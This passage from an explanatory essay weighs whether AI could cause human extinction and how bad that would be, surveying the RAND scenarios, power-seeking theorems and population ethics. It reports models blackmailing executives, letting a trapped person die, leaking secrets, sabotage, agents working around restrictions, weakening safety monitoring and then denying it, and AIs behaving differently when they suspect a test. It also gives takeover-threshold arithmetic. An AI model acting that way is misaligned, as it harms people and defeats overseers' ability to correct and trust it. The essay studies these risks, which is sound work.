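The overheating scenario came closest to refuting the team's hypothesis. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report as calling it "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles, but much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable for humans.

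RAND found that extinction by any of these means would be immensely hard to bring about, and implausible unless somebody intended it. Vermeer still thinks it isn't absurd to say that AI could kill everyone. He lists four things an AI would need to do so: the objective of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without humans. He considers it plausible that someone will create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

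A wide capability gap would make an AI more likely to meet the conditions for human extinction in RAND's study, apart from having extinction as its objective. A superintelligence's skill at strategy should help it deceive people and gain control of machines. It could also design robots to replace the workers it depended on. RAND's study is therefore more reassuring about an AI slightly ahead of humans than about one far ahead.

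A different objection applies to the finding about intent, which covers only the three scenarios the team examined. None of them involves an AI that has already taken over and is expanding its industry. MIRI's argument about waste heat concerns that case, and it doesn't require the AI to aim for human extinction.

### How many people would be left

Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive:

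8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000

He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, which would require a disaster to kill about 99.99994 per cent of people. Each additional nine in that percentage requires killing people who are harder to reach.

The 820,000 survivors might not be able to help one another. If they were spread evenly over the land outside Antarctica, each person would have about 165 square kilometres. Real survivors would be less evenly spread, because whole islands or valleys might escape. People there would have neighbours and probably some way of getting food, while survivors in a ruined city might have neither.

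A small population can survive thousands of years of isolation and still be in great danger once a more powerful group wants its land. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland roughly 10,000 years ago, and a population that probably numbered only in the thousands lived there in isolation until British colonists arrived in 1803. Within about 30 years, violence and disease had reduced the Aboriginal Tasmanians to a few hundred, although their descendants live there today.

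RAND's report, as The Sociable quotes it, accepts that survivors would be much more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. A drought that would do little harm to a country with global trade might kill everyone in a village that had lost its seed stores. Extinction could therefore follow long after the disaster that made it possible, but the delay could also give survivors time to recover, particularly if no AI was still working against them.

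### An enemy with time

Critics of the RAND study argue that it overstates how hard extinction would be, because an AI needn't rely on a single method. RAND's own report says that a capable adversary might use several together. Each method would then need to kill only some of the people the others had missed. But all of them could still miss the same people, since living on a remote island may protect someone from several kinds of disaster.

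One argument in the discussion around Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* is that killing a population is easy for whoever already controls it, as many genocides have shown, and that an AI in permanent control would not need to act quickly. In past genocides some people escaped across borders or hid with neighbours, but if an AI controlled the whole world, there would be no other country to escape to.

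Time makes a large difference to the arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 isolated communities survive the first disaster, and that an AI searching for them has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance that it destroys them all is:

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

On average, ten communities would remain. If the AI searched again with the same success rate, each community would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving both searches, and the chance that none survived would be 0.9999^1000, or about 90 per cent. After a third search it would be 99.9 per cent. Communities that had escaped once would probably be harder to find the next time, so the chance that none survived would rise more slowly than this. But being scattered still protects people much better against a single disaster than against an enemy that keeps searching.

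A superintelligence could also invent something that RAND never considered, just as nobody in 1900 would have listed a nuclear bomb among the ways to destroy a city. The three scenarios therefore shouldn't be treated as a complete list, but an unknown technology can't be assessed, and it would still have to reach everyone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes most accounts of extinction from AI as vague and lacking concrete steps. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that every step from an initial failure to extinction, including people's failure to adapt and recover, needs its own evidence. By this standard, AI's record in mathematics is evidence that it might invent surprising things, but not that it could find every survivor.

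An AI might kill everyone by making the Earth uninhabitable. The scholarly review *Extinction of the human species* notes that the planet has been through cataclysms that might have wiped out humans if they had happened today. People in sealed shelters could survive the heat for a while, but they would need power, food and spare parts for as long as it lasted. An AI that had taken over could cut off their supplies or simply wait. This seems the most plausible way for everyone to die after a takeover, because the AI wouldn't have to find people or even think about them.

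All these replies depend on the AI being able to keep its own computers running. An AI slightly more capable than humans might kill most people and then lose the electricity it needed to kill the rest, but one far enough ahead could probably kill everyone.

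## Whether an AI would have a motive to kill or to spare

An AI that could kill everyone might have no reason to. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically what most possible goals would lead an AI to do. Others have put current models in situations where pursuing a goal means harming people.

### Keeping options open

Suppose an AI must choose between two doors. One leads to a single outcome, and the other to a room where the AI can pick any of three. If we know nothing about its goal, its favourite outcome is equally likely to be any of the four, so the room is the better choice with probability 3/4.

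Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They considered every order in which a list of values can be assigned to the outcomes, and showed that in many environments, at least half of the orders make it best to keep more options open. For example, if the four outcomes are worth 10, 3, 2 and 1, the 10 is in the room in 18 of the 24 possible orders. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the share can be larger when there are more options. In their small example, avoiding shutdown is best in at least three-quarters of the orders.

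An AI can reach many outcomes if it stays on, but only one if it is shut down. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man. If we keep the rules but replace the scoring system with an arbitrary one, the player usually still does better by not dying straight away.

Turner and colleagues also conjecture that such an AI would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. But they write that their results don't prove that a superintelligence would seek power. The theorem covers agents that always choose the best action in a simplified world, and real AI is rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues also don't know when seeking power would lead an agent to disempower others. And developers usually try to specify good goals rather than pick them at random.

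### What most goals can't tell us

Counting outcomes gives different answers depending on how we describe them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the single "off" state with a place called Dreamland, where an AI must stay forever and can only do harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland contains seven states and the rest of the world contains three, the same reasoning implies that a random goal favours Dreamland with probability 7/10. If so, developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. The objection that no sensible AI would care which sheep it counted relies on what the AI values rather than on the number of outcomes.

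Thorstad also points out that people don't do everything that would help them get what they want. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, for example, even though the money would help with many goals, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Power-seeking would end in catastrophe only if an AI cared so little about people that it accepted their permanent disempowerment to gain power, and the theorem doesn't show that an AI would.

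In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence has random desires. In a single choice between two actions, those desires are equally likely to favour either one. Gallow finds some biases in more complicated choices. The AI is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance or allow more choices later, and in many cases to keep its present desires. For example, suppose it can either keep its desires and then choose between two outcomes, or change them in a way that settles which outcome it will choose. If it values the three possible futures independently and at random, there is a 2/3 probability that its favourite is one of the two in which it keeps its desires.

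Gallow doubts that these biases make extermination likely. Killing everyone would remove a threat to the AI's future choices, but people also create new choices for it. An attempt would also leave a lot to chance, because its result would depend on how people responded. A preference for more choices isn't the same as a preference for survival. If an AI could take a safe option that ended a game or play Russian roulette and face more choices if it lived, an AI with random desires would usually prefer the roulette. A bias can also make an action more likely than its alternatives while leaving it very unlikely. People asked to choose a number up to a billion tend to choose round numbers, but few would choose exactly 500 million.

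Gallow's calculation assumes that we can't infer anything about how an AI views one future from how it views similar ones. This assumption is unrealistic for most goals we can name. An AI that wants digits of pi would like nearly every future in which it has more computers, so it has a much stronger reason to gather resources than an AI with random desires. In an online discussion, Gallow defended the assumption as the most natural way to represent the orthogonality thesis and asked critics which probabilities they would use. To answer, the critics would need evidence about the goals that training produces.

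### The attraction of absolute power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) agrees that we often can't predict which option an AI will choose without knowing its goal. An AI that likes most outcomes mainly needs the power to prevent the few bad ones, while an AI that likes very few needs the power to bring one of those about. But Tarsney argues that almost any goal makes absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome, attractive.

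For example, suppose there are 99 possible outcomes and an AI values each one at random between 0 and 1. On average, its favourite is worth 0.99 and an outcome chosen by chance is worth 0.5. If a failed attempt to take absolute power is worth nothing, an AI with no influence over events should make the attempt when its chance of success is above:

0.5 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 51 per cent

If an AI's present situation is already worth 0.9, it should wait until its chance of a successful takeover is above 91 per cent. A wider capability gap would improve that chance, so the AI might attempt a takeover it would once have avoided. Giving AIs a good life under human control would raise the threshold, but this would prevent an attempt only if their chance of success stayed below the new threshold.

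Tarsney doesn't claim that AIs will have random goals, and leaves aside the possibility that they dislike seeking power. One agent's power needn't reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept anyone else's choice, then each has the power to decide what the group eats. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

Even an AI that wanted absolute power might not want to kill people once it had that power, and none of these results predicts whether it would.

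### Letting a person die

Experiments give some evidence about how models treat people who stand in their way. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several companies, which Salib (2025) describes in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*. Each model managed a fictional company's email, and in some versions researchers also gave it a harmless goal, such as promoting American industry. The model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Five leading models tried to blackmail the executive in 79 to 96 per cent of runs.

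In the most extreme version, the executive was in a locked server room that was running out of oxygen. The models could cancel the automatic call for help, and on average did so in about 60 per cent of runs. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled it in 94 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 65 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did.

Models also caused harm when nobody threatened them. In another test, a company adopted plans that conflicted with the model's goal, and a competitor asked for the company's secrets. All 16 models leaked them, at rates from 4 to 100 per cent. In the control tests, no model blackmailed anyone and there was only one leak, so the models weren't causing harm for its own sake.

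The developer and blogger Simon Willison called the lethal scenario "particularly contrived". The researchers had limited the models' options, for instance by including emails in which colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind. Salib expects that many models would otherwise have tried persuasion before blackmail. The models may also have recognised that the situation was fictional, but they caused less harm in runs where they suspected a test, so the results might understate the harm they would cause in a real situation.

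Anthropic's experiment is better evidence about an AI that fears humans than about one that has already defeated them. Saving the executive meant the model would lose its position altogether. An AI in control of the world might have to give up only about a billionth of its resources to keep everyone alive, so even one that failed the test might spare humanity. Still, the results show that most of these models had no firm rule against letting someone die.

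*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) studied how language models value people's lives relative to other things. The researchers asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for a scale of values that would explain the choices. They used this scale to estimate exchange rates, such as how much of another good a model treats as equal to a human life. They concluded that language models have coherent value systems and that some models valued AIs above certain people.

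The models had nothing at stake in these answers, and a model forced to choose between two outcomes will appear to rank them even if it would normally refuse to. A model's answers may also differ from its actions. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it answered no and gave good moral reasons. That shows an understanding of morality, but many models in Anthropic's study could probably also have explained why blackmail is wrong.

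### How retraining changed the results

Anthropic later investigated why its models had behaved so badly. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) says the main cause was probably that safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations. When Claude had to act as an agent, it apparently treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like the AIs in science fiction. It behaved worse when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude.

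If this explanation is right, the blackmail came more from imitation than from a settled desire to survive. That would make the behavior easier to correct, but a powerful AI that imitated a fictional villain could still kill people.

Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on thousands of examples in which an AI refused to do harm, but its average rate of harmful behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced the rate to about 1 per cent, although the advice was very different from the tests. In separate experiments, training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

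Good results on one test don't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the blackmail test, it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't received that training.

Newer models still do some harmful things. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in a fictional AI company that was running an experiment the model had objected to on AI welfare grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did so once. The other ten models never interfered secretly, but most sometimes interfered openly without permission, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 runs.

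Twenty runs are too few to rule out rare behaviour. By a standard calculation, a model that never interferes secretly in 20 runs might still do so up to about 16 per cent of the time. Lynch and colleagues also adjusted their scenarios to find failures, so the rates don't show how often models misbehave in ordinary work.

In another fictional scenario, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a $35,000 payment from investors in one run, but in another it warned the investors even though the founder had told it to stop. This suggests that an AI may defy one person to protect another, so disobedience is weak evidence that an AI doesn't care about people. An AI that defied its operators for moral reasons could still be dangerous if its judgement was poor.

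### Agents that wouldn't stop

AI agents have also misbehaved outside fictional scenarios. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 such cases by mid-October 2026. That month, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, Claude met a restriction during a task and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

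ABC News reported two cases in which OpenAI's agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause might be "benign" over-persistence, but that the company had no satisfying explanation.

The incidents are evidence of persistence, not hostility. The agents mostly kept doing work people had given them, much as o1 did in the security exercise Yudkowsky describes. A habit of treating people's rules as obstacles would do more damage in a more capable AI, because fewer restrictions could stop it. But such a habit doesn't show that the AI would want to control the world, and an agent that is only trying to finish a limited task may stop when the task is done.

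### Whether concern for people would last

People can correct an AI's values only while they have some control over it, so an AI would probably have to learn concern for people before the capability gap became too wide.

Thorstad thinks a superintelligence could learn to care about people even if its training were far from perfect. Someone who helps an old woman across the road could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, but that doesn't make their kindness a matter of luck, because upbringing and moral learning make some values much more likely than others. Kutasov and colleagues found that improvements in Claude's behaviour survived further training by trial and error, which developers often use to make models more capable.

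An AI that cared about people might protect that concern for the same reason other AIs would protect their goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes that rational agents must preserve their goals. If the paper is right, an AI might resist less when people tried to correct its values, but any good values it had might also be less secure.

On the pessimistic view, an AI's concern for people could stay the same while its incentive to harm them grew. Suppose an AI values humanity's survival at 100. It would let people live if it could gain only 10 by killing everyone, but it would kill them if greater capability raised that gain to 1,000. Thorstad calls this problem "rapid swamping" and doubts that anyone has shown AIs will have such extreme priorities. An AI that refused to kill people under any circumstances would also spare them, however much it could gain.

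Training may bring models closer to that kind of refusal, but a failure rate of 1 per cent would still be dangerous in a very powerful AI. If a million copies each faced the same choice once, about 10,000 would do the harmful thing. Other copies might stop them, but perhaps not if a single failure were enough to cause a catastrophe.

Good behaviour under supervision may not show whether an AI would refuse to kill people once it was free to act. Suppose we think an AI is equally likely to care about people or to behave well only because they can correct it. If both kinds of AI would pass every test, we should still think the two equally likely after a thousand tests. Researchers can make a test look like a real opportunity to escape control, but a more capable AI would probably be better at recognising the test.

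Models in Anthropic's 2025 study behaved better when they suspected a test, but Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no clear sign of doing so in the 2026 sabotage tests. It mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, and it secretly interfered in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. These numbers are too small to show much.

An AI could also behave well under supervision and badly afterwards without having planned to deceive anyone. Conversation training didn't fully prepare Claude to act as an agent, and humanity's loss of control would change an AI's situation far more. Anthropic later improved Claude's behaviour as an agent by training it to give ethical advice, so good values can carry over to unfamiliar situations. But Anthropic could study the failure and retrain its models, which humans might not be able to do after a takeover.

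## How bad human extinction would be

People who agree about how likely extinction is may still disagree about how much to give up to prevent it, because they disagree about what would be lost. Killing eight billion people would be terrible on almost any moral view. Philosophers are divided over whether the end of humanity would be a further loss on top of the deaths and, if so, how large.

### Parfit's three cases

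In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the 99 per cent war and extinction was very much greater than the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, though he expected most people to believe the opposite.

If we count only deaths, the majority is right, because the 99 per cent war kills nearly everyone and extinction adds only the last 80 million. But Parfit also considered the future. The Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so nearly all of human history could still be to come. The survivors of the 99 per cent war might have descendants who live through that history. Parfit thought this should persuade people who care about total happiness and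 those who care more about science, art and moral progress.

Parfit's argument depends on the survivors' chance of recovering. If peace would guarantee a long future, and the survivors of the 99 per cent war would have only a 30 per cent chance of rebuilding, that war would destroy 70 per cent of the future on average. Extinction would destroy only the remaining 30 per cent. Parfit's ranking therefore holds only if the survivors have a better than even chance of rebuilding.

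### The people who would die

On the simplest account, extinction is bad because it harms the people alive at the time. It would cause them pain and terror and deprive them of the rest of their lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the average remaining life expectancy at about 40 years, so killing everyone would take away roughly 320 billion years of life.

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion through contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. On this theory, extinction can be wrong because of the suffering, early deaths and psychological harm it causes, but the loss of civilisation or future births doesn't in itself make it wrong.

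Critics object that this account implies too little is wrong with a gentle extinction. If everybody became infertile but lived out a normal life, nobody would die early. Defenders can reply that many people would lose the chance to have children, and the last generation would grow old with nobody to run its hospitals. If critics removed those harms from the example too, defenders would have to accept that nothing bad was left. That may be hard to believe, but it matters less for an AI that kills everyone, because the account implies that this would be worse than any war or plague in history.

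### The people who would never be born

About 130 million babies are born each year. If that continued for a million years, which is roughly how long a typical mammal species lasts, the number of future people would be:

130 million × 1 million = 1.3 × 10¹⁴

If humanity survives, 130 trillion people could live in the future, about 16,000 times as many as are alive now. The philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and Nick Bostrom both argue that losing a future of this scale would make extinction far worse than the deaths alone.

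Bostrom's best-known calculation, from 2013, assumes a billion people living on Earth for a billion years. If each person lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸). He considered this conservative because it leaves out settlements in space and minds that run on computers.

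These calculations normally rely on the total view, according to which the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. Parfit showed why many people find this view hard to accept. Ten billion people with wonderful lives, each worth 100, have a total wellbeing of 1 trillion. Two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, each worth 1, have a total of 2 trillion. According to the total view, the second world is better, a result Parfit called the "repugnant conclusion".

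But someone can reject the total view and still think future people matter a great deal. If each future life counted for only a thousandth as much as a present one, 130 trillion of them would still outweigh everyone now alive by 16 to 1. It is more troubling that future lives might contain more suffering than happiness, since a larger number would then make the future worse. Ord and Bostrom are hopeful about the quality of those lives, and anyone who counts them as a benefit has to make a similar assumption.

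### How long the future would last

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts the total view for the sake of argument but still finds these totals misleading, because preventing one catastrophe doesn't guarantee that humanity will survive for a billion years. It could still die out in the next century or the one after.

For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving for a billion years, or ten million centuries, the risk of extinction would have to be below about two in a million per century. Many people who work on the subject put the risk for this century at 15 to 20 per cent, around 100,000 times higher. So what Bostrom describes as a tiny reduction in risk would require a huge improvement in safety, maintained by generations that people today can barely influence.

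The effect on the count of future people is large. If the risk is *r* in every century, humanity can expect to survive about (1 − *r*) ÷ *r* more centuries. With 13 billion births per century and a limit of a million years, the expected numbers are:

| Risk of extinction per century | Expected future births | Multiple of present population |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52 billion | 6.5 |
| 1% | 1.3 trillion | 160 |
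| 0.01% | 82 trillion | 10,000 |
| None | 130 trillion | 16,000 |

The same model implies a limit on what one generation can achieve. Removing all the risk from this century, while leaving the risk in later centuries unchanged, adds exactly one century to humanity's expected future, whatever the value of *r*. That means 13 billion more births, which is a lot but far fewer than 130 trillion.

Thorstad applies this reasoning to an earlier estimate of the value of spending $250 billion on preventing biological catastrophes. One version of the estimate put the cost at between 13 cents and $5 per year of life saved. That rises to between $50 and $200 if other dangers bring the total risk to 20 per cent per century, and to between $250 and $1,000 if the spending reduces risk only in the near future. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Thorstad also points out that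 the world's population may shrink, so births might not continue at 130 million a year.

The usual reply is that the risk may be high now but will fall to almost nothing if humanity gets through a dangerous period. Even a small chance of this changes the result. Suppose the risk this century is 20 per cent, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that it will then vanish for a million years. Removing this century's risk would add about 21 centuries to the expected future instead of one. Bostrom thinks superintelligence that did what people wanted could lower the risk this way by protecting humanity from other dangers. Given Thorstad's criticism, the value of preventing extinction depends heavily on whether anything could make humanity permanently safe.

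### People who never exist

On person-affecting views, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist cannot be harmed, so the 130 trillion potential future people would not be victims of extinction. This fits the common belief that a couple who decide not to have a happy child wrong nobody.

Parfit's main objection to person-affecting views was that our choices affect who will exist. Suppose a government uses up the world's farmland, and the effects on everyday life change when people meet and have children. Two centuries later, nobody alive would have been born without the policy. They are poorer than the people who would have lived instead, but their lives are still worth living. The policy made none of them worse off, yet it seems clearly wrong. Person-affecting philosophers can answer that we owe decent conditions to whoever will exist,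 but don't owe it to anyone to bring them into existence.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge the idea that possible people can have no claim to existence. They argue that Finneron-Burns and the philosopher Johann Frick both assume this, though neither's moral theory requires it. If Beard and Kaczmarek are right, rejecting the total view doesn't automatically exclude future people when judging how bad extinction would be. However, there is no limit to the number of people who could exist, so nearly all such claims would have to go unmet.

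Bad lives raise another difficulty. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who would only suffer, but see no duty to create a happy one. If miserable lives make the world worse and happy lives count for nothing, any realistic future looks worse than an empty planet. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen draws on another of his papers, which rejects this inference. Someone can be neutral about happy lives without giving each a value of zero, by holding that a world with more happy people is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as one without them. The two worlds can then be impossible to rank, even if the one with more happy people also contains some misery.

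### Unfinished projects

Some philosophers explain why extinction would be bad without adding up lives. Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), asks readers to imagine living to a normal age, knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects many people would lose interest in what they were doing. A scientist might see little point in research that would cure cancer decades later. People would probably feel much the same if humanity were dying out through infertility. Scheffler concludes that much of what people value now depends on their belief that others will live after them.

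One objection is that Scheffler's story only shows how bad it is to know that extinction is coming. If an AI killed everyone without warning in an hour, nobody would have time to lose interest in anything. Scheffler can reply that the people in his story are upset because they want the research, the music and the traditions themselves to continue, and a sudden extinction would end those too.

Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, much as a species or a great work of art is, and that the proper response to such value is to preserve it. A museum that owns a Rembrandt should protect the painting, but has no duty to collect as many Rembrandts as possible. Frick can therefore think extinction would be a great loss without thinking that people should have as many children as they can.

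Frick's account is less clear about how great the loss is. A village of a thousand people might be enough to keep humanity going, and it's hard to say how many lives that would be worth. Frick could answer that people protect endangered languages and ancient buildings without settling how many lives those are worth. The account must also specify what has to survive. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns (2024) points out that philosophers use the word in many senses. Only humans can carry on humanity in the sense of a biological species, but something else might carry it on in the sense of a culture or a way of thinking. This is one reason people disagree about the value of AI successors.

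### An end to procreation

David Benatar thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, and that it would be better if people stopped having children. His argument in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) compares a person who exists with one who never does:

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Good that it is absent |
| Pleasure | Good | Not bad that it is absent |

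He argues that the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it, while the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it. So a person who never exists avoids something bad and loses nothing.

Critics ask why missing pain and missing pleasure should be treated differently. If missing pain can be good even when there is nobody it is good for, missing pleasure could be bad even when there is nobody it is bad for. Benatar answers that the difference explains what people already believe. For example, we are sad about suffering in distant countries, but nobody is sad that Mars has no happy inhabitants. Others think duties to the people who will exist explain these beliefs equally well. They also find Benatar's conclusion too extreme to accept, because it implies that starting a life of bliss with a single pinprick in it is very slightly worse than not starting it.

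Benatar does not support killing anyone, because people who already exist have an interest in staying alive. He therefore distinguishes extinction in which the last people die naturally from extinction in which they are killed. On his view, an AI that exterminated humanity would wrong eight billion people, even though preventing future births would be no loss.

### How people judge Parfit's cases

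Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction about what most people think. They asked 1,251 people in Britain to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. They used 80 per cent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Those who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. In the basic version, 83 per cent of participants gave that ranking, but only 23 per cent of those who did thought the difference between the second and third was greater.

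Other participants answered altered versions, and the team repeated the study with 855 people in the United States. Each percentage is the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, meaning they chose the second difference.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people infertile | 47% | 29% |
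| A reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| The survivors' future will be long and extremely good | 77% | 67% |

All the changes increased the share in both countries, though the American result for infertility could have been due to chance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that most people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term future. People come closer to Parfit's view when the deaths are less prominent or the future is more prominent. Among 196 Oxford students, the share rose from 37 per cent in the basic version to 77 per cent when the future would be extremely good. The team also tested 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad even in the basic version.

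Participants given the reminder read that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe, and those given the version with a very good future read that it would recover. Some people may have changed their answer because they became more confident about recovery, not because they started caring about future people. Participants who did better on a test of careful thinking were also more likely to agree with Parfit. This is weak evidence that he was right, since careful thinkers can make the same mistake.

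In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), between 66 and 70 per cent of participants in two American samples and a Chinese one said extinction within a century would be bad, and 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good. In the earlier study by Schubert and colleagues, 78 per cent of Americans called extinction bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die, so many people seem to accept more than one of the philosophers' accounts. But when Americans ranked eight issues by importance, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

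### When to build superintelligence

The choice between these accounts can reverse a practical decision. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom asks when people should launch superintelligence if they consider only the interests of those now alive. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, it cures ageing and gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a risk *x* of disaster, launching immediately increases average life expectancy if:

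(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. The limit is that high because the gain in lifespan is enormous. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. Giving less weight to the distant future, with a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, also lowers the limit from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent.

People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. On average, each person has about a 1 in 40 chance of dying during a year's delay. Suppose the risk of disaster is 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its value each year. A year's wait lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, while deaths during that year lower people's chance of a much longer life by only about 1.25 points, so they should wait. In Bostrom's model, the best delay is about nine years. If the risk falls by only a hundredth of its value each year, a year's wait lowers it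 by half a point, which is less than the 1.25 points lost to deaths, so they should launch at once.

Including future people reverses that last recommendation. Cutting the risk by half a percentage point would save 650 billion future lives on average (0.005 × 130 trillion), while about 62 million people would die during the year's delay. On the total view, people should therefore keep waiting for as long as AI gets safer faster than other threats to humanity build up. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best on this view. Frick's account also seems to favour waiting, since humanity would survive a delay but not a disaster.

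Even people now alive have different interests. If superintelligence added 20 years to everyone's life, a person with 60 years left who wanted to maximise their expected lifespan should accept a risk of up to 25 per cent, and a person with 5 years left should accept up to 80 per cent. Bostrom adds that the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch. This calculation also does not account for consent. Someone who thinks killing is wrong, as Benatar does, may deny that a longer expected lifespan entitles a developer to gamble with eight billion lives.

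In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A reader on an online forum complained that the paper leaves out almost all the moral and practical problems, and that people would quote it in favour of speed anyway. Bostrom apparently replied that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct all things considered, but that it might deserve some weight in a more complicated ethics.

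On such a mixed view, giving future people very little weight could change the decision. In the example where the risk falls by a hundredth of its value each year, waiting lowers the chance that people now alive get longer lives by a net 0.75 percentage points, equivalent to about 60 million people losing their longer lives. The 650 billion future lives would outweigh this loss if each counted for more than about one ten-thousandth of a present life. If other dangers keep the risk of extinction at 20 per cent every century, far fewer future lives are at stake, and each would need to count for thousands of times more.

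## Whether surviving AIs or a human remnant would lessen the loss

An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to continue human science, art or philosophy, whereas an AI that killed everyone would survive and might settle the galaxies that humans never reached. If what it did there had value, less would be lost than after an asteroid strike. If it had no value, more might be lost, because an AI spreading through space might prevent another species on Earth from evolving intelligence and aliens from settling nearby stars. Both could still happen after an asteroid strike.

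This possibility also makes the phrase "human extinction" ambiguous. Bostrom has defined humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count any descendants of comparable moral status as human, even non-biological ones. By these definitions, AIs could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) adds that many people in technology who want "posthumans" to replace our species expect to become posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or copying their minds onto computers. Many of them reject replacement by a separate AI.

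### AIs as offspring

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by trial and error, thinks people should welcome AI successors. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable because nobody runs the world as a whole, so nobody can stop researchers from working out how intelligence works. He said that researchers won't stop at human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. In his view, the successors could be AIs or humans augmented by AI.

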